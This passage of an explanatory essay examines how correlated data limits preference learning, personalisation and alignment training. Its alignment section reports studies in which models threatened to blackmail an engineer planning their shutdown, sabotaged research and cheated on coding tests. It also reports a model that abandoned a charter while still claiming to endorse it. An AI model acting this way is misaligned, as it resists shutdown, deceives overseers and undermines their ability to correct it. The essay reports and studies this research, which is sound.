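A 60:40 split could therefore mean a small average difference that most people roughly share, or a large average difference with much disagreement. Counting the unknowns also shows that pairwise choices cannot determine the model. Once we fix the zero point and the scale, a model of three options has four unknown numbers, but the three possible pairs give only three equations. With ten options, there are 53 unknowns and 45 equations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices between three options provide the missing information.

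In a test on artificial data with strong correlations and equal average scores, each method predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A probit model trained on choices between three options was right 79% of the time, compared with about 50% when trained on pairs, which is no better than guessing.

The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi preferences, the model was 68% accurate after training on choices between three options and 65% accurate after training on pairs. A standard model that ignores correlations was 66% accurate. For films and jokes, the model trained on three-way choices did better than the one trained on pairs but about the same as the standard model. Some films and dishes are more popular than others, and a model can predict many choices from popularity alone.

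Correlations matter more when a system has to offer several options. The researchers asked which two kinds of sushi would make the best menu. The standard model's best menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, both popular. The model trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. More people then found a favourite on the menu. An assistant that models only the average popularity of its replies might similarly offer a grieving person two versions of the same consolation.

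InstructGPT's contractors supplied some of this missing information. A ranking of nine responses contains 84 groups of three, but the training method split each ranking into pairs and fitted a single score to each response. Using the full rankings would still require a lot of data, because every pair of options has to appear in enough of the choices. Doubling the number of options therefore roughly quadruples the data needed, unless the model can infer some correlations from similarities between the options.

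The theorem also assumes that nobody records which comparisons came from the same person. If each person in the first town compared several pairs, and the data linked those comparisons, a learner could see that people who chose the prayer over the secular advice usually chose the scripture over it too. A million single judgements from different people can't show which preferences go together in this way.

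### More items or more raters

A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgements could collect one on each of 10,000 items (prompts with their candidate responses) or ten on each of 1,000. The experiments with prompts, responses and candidate sets didn't compare different numbers of raters, so they don't show which is better. The formula for groups gives a starting point.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer a new assistant to an old one. Each item is now a group, and each judgement of it comes from a different person. Let b be the variance between items and w the variance between people's judgements of the same item. If preparing an item costs c and each judgement costs j, the best number of judgements per item is

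√((c / j) × (w / b))

When items cost almost nothing, one judgement per item is best, because each new judgement then adds a new situation as well as a new opinion. If preparing an item costs as much as four judgements, and the variance among judgements of the same item (w) is four times the variance between items (b), four judgements per item is best. Deliberately varied candidates cost more to prepare and check than random ones, which is a reason to show each set to several people.

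The total number of annotators matters separately. The next table applies the formula for groups to three datasets, treating each annotator as a group. HH is the public dataset Song and colleagues started from, and Community Alignment is a dataset Zhang and colleagues collected with their new method. For illustration, the last column assumes that differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation and that each annotator contributed equally.

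| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | about 2,300 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | about 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | about 55,700 |

On this assumption, PRISM's effective size for estimating what people in general prefer would be about six times that of HH, although it has less than a sixth as many comparisons. More judgements from the same 115 people could never raise HH's effective size above 2,300. If annotators hardly differed, the ranking would depend mostly on the number of comparisons.

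How much annotators differ depends on whom the developer hires and what they judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new group, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. Adding more contractors of the same kind could therefore have raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. But these contractors had passed the same screening test, followed the same detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, all of which makes annotators more alike. People differed a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which recruited representative samples and offered real alternatives.

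Collecting several judgements of each item becomes more valuable when the aim is to learn how people disagree. A single judgement can't show whether an item divides people. If opinion is evenly split, two raters will agree half the time, but ten will be unanimous only about once in 500 items. Detecting smaller minorities takes more raters. If one person in ten holds a view, a panel of ten will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 22 raters to have a 90% chance of including it.

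Some training methods also need repeated judgements of the same item. Assmus and colleagues' method estimates how much better one segment is than another from the proportion, p, of evaluators who prefer it, using the formula ln(p / (1 − p)). If seven evaluators out of ten prefer the first segment, the estimated difference is about 0.85. With one evaluator, p is either 0 or 1, so the estimate is infinite. A conventional reward model can be trained with one judgement per item because it pools evidence from similar items, but this depends on those items being similar in the ways that matter.

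Community Alignment combines both approaches. Most of its prompts cover a wide range of topics, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Those judgements can show that people disagree about how to comfort someone after a loss. Learning whether the people who prefer a prayer also prefer traditional advice about raising children requires the same people to respond to many prompts. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

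## Studies of individuals: what one long interaction reveals

Someone who talks to the same assistant every day for a year supplies thousands of correlated observations. These are the right data for learning what that person values, and correlation only means that each remark adds less than an unrelated one would. They are less useful for learning what people in general value, because the whole year is one setting and the ceiling for groups applies however long the person keeps talking.

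Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a version of this for preference comparisons. Suppose m people each judge n pairs of responses, and a developer uses these judgements to estimate a reward model's error across the whole population. Let W be the average variance of the error within one person's judgements, and B the variance between people's average errors. When m is large, the estimate is wrong by at most about

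√(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m)

with probability 1 − δ. As in the formula for groups, more judgements from the same people shrink only W/n, so a fixed number of judgements gives the smallest bound when each comes from a different person.

### Five hundred turns about a house

Suppose a woman exchanges 500 turns with an assistant while renovating her house. The turns share a topic, and those from the week the roof leaks share a mood. She writes throughout as a client paying builders, so her messages reveal little about her as a friend or a colleague. The assistant's replies also make the turns more correlated. If an early reply sorts the options by price, she will probably respond about price, and the next reply will discuss price again.

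The formula for groups gives a rough idea of what this costs. Say the 500 turns cover 25 decisions, with 20 turns on each, and two turns about the same decision have a correlation of 0.5 in how much weight she gives to price. The history is then worth about 48 independent turns on that subject, which may be plenty. It could provide good evidence about:

- how she trades money against durability, appearance and delay
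- whether she consults her husband or overrules him
- how she treats a builder who has made an expensive mistake
- whether she follows planning rules that nobody is likely to enforce

It would provide very little about:

- how she would comfort a grieving friend
- what she thinks she owes to strangers
- how important religion is to her
- whether she would lie to protect a colleague

For the second list, the renovation is a single setting within her life, and another 500 turns about tiles wouldn't help much.

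Some of the choices a person makes when renovating her house will be ambiguous. She may want wide doorways because they raise the price of the house or because her father uses a wheelchair. If she mentions in turn 340 of a conversation that he is moving in, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Short excerpts from many people's renovation conversations would usually miss a remark like this.

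### How much more data helps

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, measured how much a person's recent film ratings help predict their later ones. They used 551 cases in which members of the website MovieLens guessed how they would rate a film they hadn't seen, then rated it at least a day later. They also trained recommenders on up to 33 million earlier ratings. One recommender, which describes each person and each film by a short list of numbers, made predictions that correlated at 0.42 with the later ratings when it lacked members' ratings from the current month. Adding those ratings raised the correlation to 0.54. Much of this gain probably came from new members, who accounted for nearly a third of the cases. The version without the current month's ratings had no data on them, although they had typically rated about 100 films by the time they made their guesses.

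The members' own guesses did better still, with a correlation of 0.69. The best combination of the recommenders reached 0.59, and adding a member's guess to it reduced the squared error by 26%. But adding the member's earlier guesses about other films brought no detectable improvement, even when the researchers gave more weight to similar films. If what people say about some films can't replace asking them about another, a year of remarks about houses is unlikely to replace asking someone how they want to be comforted.

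The recommenders were, however, about as good as members at ranking a member's own films. On a separate set of old, popular films that members had rated long before but later reported as unseen, the trained recommenders matched or slightly beat the members' guesses. Those members had typically rated almost 2,000 films, but these films also had more ratings from other people, so we can't tell from this result how much the long personal histories contributed.

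How soon more data from one person stops helping depends on what the model has already learned about people in general. Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements from many people, each labelled with the person who made it. The model learned a set of features that people care about, and scored each response as a sum of these features, using different weights for each person. For a new person, it kept the features fixed and learned only the weights. About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt it well, and more helped only slightly.

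These were simulated people, each defined by whether they liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so identifying such a person completely takes at least 13 comparisons if likes and dislikes are equally common. Thirty is not far above that minimum. A real person's values could take many more comparisons to identify, especially if they depend on context.

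### Can models use a long history?

Even if a history contains the evidence, an assistant may fail to use it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences across 20 topics, each paired with a later question. Each preference appears as a direct statement, a choice between options, and a passing remark in a longer dialogue. In a typical case, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would recommend jazz. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question.

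The table shows how often three models respected a directly stated preference when recommending restaurants to travellers. For the columns marked "reminded", the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminded | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
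| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Newer models have long since replaced all three, but the results are still informative. After 300 turns, o1-preview rarely applied the preference unprompted but could nearly always find it when reminded, so its failures came mostly from not using the preference rather than from forgetting it. The other two models failed at that length even with the reminder.

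PrefEval cannot show how much a longer history reveals about a user, because it lengthened histories with turns from other people's conversations and added no data about the user. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark with more realistic histories. It has more than 180 histories of 20 simulated people, whose preferences change as events happen in their lives.

Its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 simulated people, who mostly reveal their preferences while asking for something else. A request to polish an email, for example, might mention what the writer eats. Leading models at the time got only 37–48% of the answers right. Removing unrelated conversations, which shortened the histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the models' main difficulty was interpreting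 the evidence rather than finding it.

The errors suggest that the models relied on assumptions about groups. Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the person, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. A long history is most valuable for preferences that go against the stereotype, because knowledge of other people is misleading there. The models also often confused the user's preferences with someone else's, and got only 17.5% right when they had to tell the two apart. If the woman renovating her house pasted in a message from her husband demanding the cheapest windows, a model might conclude that she wanted to save money.

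The same researchers trained a small model to read each history in pieces and keep notes of at most about 2,000 tokens. Using only the notes, it scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions, while a version trained to read all 32,000 tokens scored 53.8%. A short summary can preserve most of the useful information when many turns repeat the same few preferences.

A summary can also lose useful details. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built histories of about 400,000 tokens for 200 users, spread over social media, a chatbot, a companion character and a calendar. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent that searched the files, scored 53.7% overall. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read the full history and 49.4% when it worked from a summary. Using the summary raised its score for personalised chat answers from 46.6% to 57.7%, but lowered its score for finding a half-remembered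 post from 48.8% to 6.2%. A summary might similarly keep "prefers durable materials" and drop the one mention of her father's wheelchair.

This benchmark starts from more than a million records of real behaviour, but its users are artificial. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's history from the pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote the artificial users' personalities and conversations. Pooling probably removes some of the quirks that make one person's history useful.

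### Borrowing from other people

An assistant could fill the gaps in one person's history with data from others. It might find people who made similar choices about their houses, then look at what they wanted when a friend died. This can work only if the two kinds of preference are correlated.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, tested a simple version. They collected eight answers to each of about 10,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. Each simulated user was a different weighted mixture of the ten. A new user arrived with feedback on five random prompts, which might have nothing to do with the question they were about to ask. The method then worked as follows:

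1. It represented each user by the average difference between the answers they liked and those they disliked.
2. It found the 20 most similar people among 10,000 earlier users, each of whom had given feedback on 50 prompts.
3. From those people's histories, it picked the three prompts closest to the new question and showed the chatbot the answers they had preferred.

This worked only slightly better than showing the chatbot the user's own off-topic history. Some of the benefit of showing examples was also unrelated to the user. In a related test, showing the chatbot answers that users disliked, wrongly labelled as their favourites, still worked better than showing it no examples, probably because stronger models had written those answers.

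PAL, a method from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses other people's data in a more structured way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few *prototypes*, or typical sets of preferences. The method learns the prototypes from everybody's data, then learns only the mixture proportions for each new person. In theory, the number of comparisons a new person must supply grows with the number of prototypes, which can be far smaller than the number of dimensions the model uses to represent a text.

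In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 91.6% of new people's choices after ten comparisons from each. An earlier personalised method managed about 55%, since it treated all new people alike. But the choices were artificial, with one group always preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones. PAL described each person as a mixture of two prototypes. Because the two proportions must add up to 1, it had only one number to learn about each person. The researchers acknowledge that the method won't generalise to people whose preferences don't fit any mixture of the prototypes. More comparisons from such a person would not fix this unless the developer also added a prototype.

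*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) shares information between groups rather than individuals. The method is meant to serve minorities that contribute little data. Its reward model has a shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, and separate weights for each group. The paper compares this with training a separate reward model for each group. Both methods then train the language model to improve results for whichever group is worst off. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. In the first, the minority mainly wanted positive film reviews and the majority wanted short ones. In the second, the minority wanted mathematical solutions taught through guiding questions, while the majority mainly wanted brevity.

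| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority had little data of its own. In mathematics, it became a slight disadvantage once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Data from other people may pull a group's estimated preferences towards theirs, so sharing is worthwhile only while the group's own data is too sparse to rely on. The same should apply to an individual. An assistant might reasonably start from what similar people want, but it should rely on this less as it learns more about its user, and continue relying on it for longer on subjects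 the user has never raised.

All three methods had an easier task than they would with real people, because their designers built the users or groups from a few known components. Nobody knows how well someone's taste in windows predicts what they want from a friend, and experiments with simulated users can't show this.

### What watching someone cannot settle

People choose what to discuss with an assistant, so topics are not missing from their conversation history at random. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one star. Their ratings therefore provide much more information about films they were drawn to than about films they avoided. Someone who never mentions religion to an assistant may not be religious, or may consider it too private to discuss with an assistant.

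Silence is hard to interpret. Nearly 64% of the events behind PersonaMem-v3 were skipped posts, and a skip can mean dislike, distraction or hurry. PersonaMem-v3 ignored isolated skips and accepted a preference as lasting only after the equivalent of 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering on a post. But repetition can mislead too, since someone may linger on 100 posts about hospital beds in one month only because a parent is briefly ill.

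People's preferences also change, some faster than others. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so taste in films seems fairly stable. Other preferences can reverse in a week, for example when someone has a child or loses a job. An assistant then has to decide whether an unusual remark is noise or a sign of a new preference, and a long history of the old preference makes it easier to get this wrong.

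The hardest problem is that the assistant influences what it observes. Suppose that after 20 turns it concludes that the woman cares mostly about price, and from then on suggests only the three cheapest options. All her choices in the other 480 turns will be cheap, even if she would gladly have paid more for reclaimed timber. The assistant can't tell from those turns whether she prefers cheap options or was just never offered anything else. Zollo and colleagues warn of such feedback loops, in which a model and its user each shape the other's behaviour.

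The assistant can break this loop by sometimes suggesting an option that doesn't fit its current picture of her, or by asking her. People may not answer, though. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the three million requests for a guess, so Chen and colleagues recommend asking about the specific items a person is deciding on. The film results also suggest that questions are most useful where the system has little data.

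Neither remedy helps if the assistant has changed her preferences. Earlier experiments cited in the film study found that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it. After a year of seeing mostly cheap fittings, the woman might sincerely prefer them. Better data could show that the assistant caused this change, but someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should serve her current preference or her earlier one.

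## Alignment training: near-copies of the test or different situations

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in invented dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic tried to correct this in its own models by training them on thousands of similar situations and, separately, on quite different ones. The results are more direct evidence about dispositions than the work on robots or video, because the tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it about ethics.

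### Ten thousand near-copies

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system's work. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well and fine-tuned the model on those. They then tested it on dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

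Every transcript showed a model resisting a temptation very like those in the test, so a lack of relevant examples can't explain this result. The problem seems to have been the responses, many of which ignored the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules. The model still behaved well in the new transcripts, but it also reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 30 million tokens to 85 million cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

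Another training set used a very different kind of conversation, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. One user, responsible for a power grid's security, wants to let automatic defences act more often without human approval because attacks are getting faster. The assistant declines to choose a threshold. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it. Nobody is threatening the assistant, and it has no tools to misuse. Yet 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies.

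Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without near-copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Better situations or better answers?

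The advice data differed from the near-copies in its answers as well as its situations. Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), and then rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this review and rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

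| Training situations | Plainer answers | Answers with better ethical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the test | 15% | about 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to users | 19% | about 1% |

Without any of this training, the rate was 22%. Better answers reduced it greatly in both rows, while changing the situation made little difference in either column. The comparison is rough because the advice dataset was about a tenth the size of the smaller set of near-copies, and even its unrewritten answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. But the table does not support the idea that different situations were enough to improve behaviour on this test.

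The case for training on different situations is that it took less data and that the model trained on advice did better on the broader assessment than the one trained on the larger set of near-copies. The near-copies also contained careful ethical reasoning, but rewriting every answer against the constitution may have produced better reasoning than a short instruction did. Although the advice data was further from the test, it wasn't necessarily more varied. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare advice about many dilemmas with the same amount of advice about a few.

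Another of their experiments changed the setting but kept the users' requests the same. They used reinforcement learning on conversations in which users made harmful requests or tried to trick the model into complying. The topics varied, but most conversations had no system prompt (the developer's opening instructions to the model) or only a short one. In some of the conversations, the researchers added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which it might be acceptable to help. Although the tools were never useful for the request, including these conversations produced a small but significant increase in how quickly the model improved on the dilemmas.

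Nobody rewrote the model's answers in this experiment, so better example answers can't explain the gain. However, the test dilemmas also involve tools, so the change made training both more varied and more like the test. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the new system prompts.

A cleaner test would use 8,000 transcripts throughout, with all the answers written in the same way, and vary only the number of distinct dilemmas, perhaps from 100 to 8,000. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test in *SIGMA*. They had Qwen 3.6-27B write one, two, four or eight pairs of training tasks from each of 935 short scenarios and then learn from its own best answers. They measured misbehaviour in Anthropic's dilemmas and, on a separate test, how far the model carried out harmful requests.

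| Pairs of tasks per scenario | Approximate number of prompts | Misbehaviour in dilemmas | Harm score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 79.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 9.8% | 16.0 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1.1% | 16.3 |
| 4 | 7,100 | 3.3% | 15.9 |
| 8 | 14,300 | 3.8% | 14.8 |

A second pair from each scenario helped with the dilemmas, but later pairs added almost nothing, much like extra robot demonstrations in the same place. By then, misbehaviour was so rare that the dilemmas could hardly have shown further improvement. The harm score had more room to fall but still changed little. Adding pairs increased the amount of data but not the number of scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether 7,480 scenarios with one pair each would have worked better than 935 with eight.

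The pairs are an example of useful correlation. The two tasks in a pair were nearly identical, but differed in one fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had authorised an action. Like the road closure in the commuter example, such a pair shows which fact matters. Two unrelated tasks, one with authorisation and one without, would differ in too many ways to show this. None of the main experiments removed the pairing, so we don't know how much it contributed.

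Zhang and colleagues tested the value of careful writing. Their system normally checked and revised each task before training. When they trained on the first drafts instead, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas after reinforcement learning was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% with the revised tasks. Both versions used the same scenarios, so better examples helped without adding situations.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also suggests that the amount of data matters less than what is in it. The paper compares 1,601 methods that automated researchers devised to correct known faults in models, such as social bias and privacy violations. It estimates the training-set size for 1,449 of them, and methods with larger sets generally didn't score better at correcting the same fault. But the methods differed in many other ways, so adding data to any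 one of them might still help.

### One domain with many situations

OpenAI's results seem at first to favour narrow data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, as well as criteria for grading the answers. They then replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning dataset with these conversations. They tested the resulting model on 53 evaluations, which other people or teams had mostly built for other purposes. It did better on 44 of them than a model trained for the same time on the ordinary data alone.

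In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average improvement was 11.3 percentage points. On impossible programming tasks that test whether a model cheats, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It also did slightly better on a general test of misalignment, but that difference could be due to chance.

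Health conversations are less correlated than neighbouring video frames, even though they all belong to one domain. In one conversation, a blogger asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the assistant should admit that it can't verify it. In another, someone needs to come off a medication safely. The two involve different people, different risks and different pressures to answer badly. Neighbouring frames from a video of a dinner share nearly everything, including the act the learner is supposed to understand.

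In terms of the formula for groups, two health conversations might be strongly correlated in vocabulary but only weakly correlated in what honesty requires. The dataset therefore resembles the random sample of families from one suburb. Its coverage of honesty may be broader than that comparison suggests, though, because health conversations may contain most of the pressures that make honesty difficult anywhere, including uncertainty, embarrassment, impatience and a wish for good news. The conversations are still not fully independent, because a language model wrote them and its outputs share recurring patterns.

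Ordinary data, which covered much more than health, also made up 95% of the training, so only the special reward for beneficial behaviour was confined to one domain. The experiment doesn't show that one domain is as good as 12, because Jagadeesh and colleagues reported the health-only results and the main results on different sets of evaluations, which means the average gains aren't comparable.

Another control shows the importance of the reward. The researchers trained a model on the same conversations from all 12 domains, but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward produced significant gains on seven. Varied situations weren't enough without feedback that picked out the right behaviour. The advice data had a similar weakness when nobody rewrote the answers. (The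 control used the full range of domains, so it doesn't directly explain the health-only result.)

The model trained on all 12 domains refused more often than the baseline in the alignment evaluations (23.9% compared with 13.2%). But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, it still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations, which suggests that it had not merely learned to refuse more often.

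### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration shows what someone did, but several principles could explain the same action. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant may value affordability, favour American culture, or just like cream cheese. More examples of the same kind won't show which of these explanations is right, just as more levels with the coin at the end didn't teach agents to seek the coin.

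Li and colleagues supply the missing reason in text. A *model spec* is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave, and often why. Their method has two stages, both after ordinary pretraining:

1. They train the model on a varied collection of artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. This stage is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
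2. They fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

The test used two copies of a small Llama model. One was trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, while the second became more likely to endorse pro-American positions on economics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the conversations also contributed.

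The documents act like a change to the observer's starting odds in the commuter example. A learner that already expects affordability to matter can attribute each cheese preference to it, even though the preferences alone don't favour that explanation.

The main experiment used Anthropic's dilemmas. The spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning examples were single conversational exchanges, whereas the test used long email tasks in which the model discovered the threat for itself. Training on both the documents and the fine-tuning examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on answers that included written reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

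Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B did not need the documents if it had enough examples with written reasoning. With the largest fine-tuning sets, misbehaviour was close to zero with or without the documents. Demonstrations therefore seem able to convey a principle too, if there are many of them and they include written reasoning.

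The spec's wording also mattered. Models trained on a bare list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

Anthropic had similar success with documents that don't resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only difficult everyday conversations.

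### How easily the lesson comes undone

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of such documents can be fragile. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow a charter of rules about fairness and qualifications, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a large model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

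Another fine-tuning run used the same decisions, except that 164 of them (2%) were changed to favour the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. After this run, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

Two per cent was also enough to make a large difference in the coin experiment, though there the unusual cases taught agents the intended goal. The labels on such decisive cases have to be right, because a few mistakes can reverse what the model learns, while a few mistakes on ambiguous cases do little harm.

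Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of particular rules. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised its success rate from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

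The experiments used an artificial task and usually only one training run per condition. Companies may also have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used. But real training data will probably contain some examples that conflict with a developer's stated principles, so the effect of those 164 decisions is worrying.

### Pointing at a concept the model already has

Most of these results would make sense if a pretrained model already had concepts such as honesty and kindness. Instead of teaching these concepts, alignment training would only have to get the model to act on the right one as well as recognise it. Repeated examples seem to draw out existing reasoning abilities in a similar way.

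On this view, training on health conversations can improve honesty in programming because both depend on the same concept. Ethical reasoning helps because it shows which concept an example illustrates. Without it, a transcript in which the model ignores a chance to commit blackmail could be an example of integrity, obedience or inattention. The hypothesis might also explain why documents worked less well for the charter. One clause gives a voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest assignments that year. A model could not work out that exact rule by reading about fairness, so it needed examples to learn it.

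Kutasov and colleagues found signs that a model can have a concept without applying it to itself. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI system had a name other than Claude. In another test, models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had learned what Claude was supposed to value but hadn't fully identified with Claude.

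Pointing a model to a concept it already has could be much easier than teaching it a new one, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose a model has 1,000 candidate concepts, and each training example rules out half of those that remain. Ten examples would be enough to leave one. But 10,000 examples that all fit the same 50 concepts would still leave those 50.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested part of the idea. They collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions, and asked people and a range of language models how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgements to spread what it learned from each rating to other actions. If it got a bad rating for stealing candy, it would lower its estimate for other kinds of theft, provided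 the model judged them similar. In the simplest version, the predicted ratings of new actions are

K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of ratings received so far, K is the table of similarities among the actions already rated, and K* is the table of similarities between those actions and the new ones.

The program had 1,000 steps to try 25 of the actions and receive ratings. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. Programs that used more human-like similarities chose better actions in both stages and chose fewer immoral ones. The result held for most of the ten qualities the researchers tried, such as honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because that depends on who is doing it.

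Errors in K* hurt performance more than errors in K. This matters for correlated data because further ratings of the same 25 actions would make y more precise but leave K* unchanged. A learner can generalize well from a few situations if it judges accurately which situations are alike. If it judges this poorly, it will apply what it learned to the wrong situations. When Wynn and colleagues deliberately corrupted the similarities in simulations, using badly corrupted ones was worse than using none. The experiments covered only brief descriptions based on one set of scenarios about justice, and the ratings were averages from English speakers in the United States. They show how existing concepts can help a learner, but not that a large model's training works this way.

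### How many dimensions do values have?

A forum essay from 2026, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that people's values can be learned only if a small number of underlying factors drive them. It relies on a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many independent demonstrations are enough to learn a policy nearly as good as an expert's:

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k / δ)

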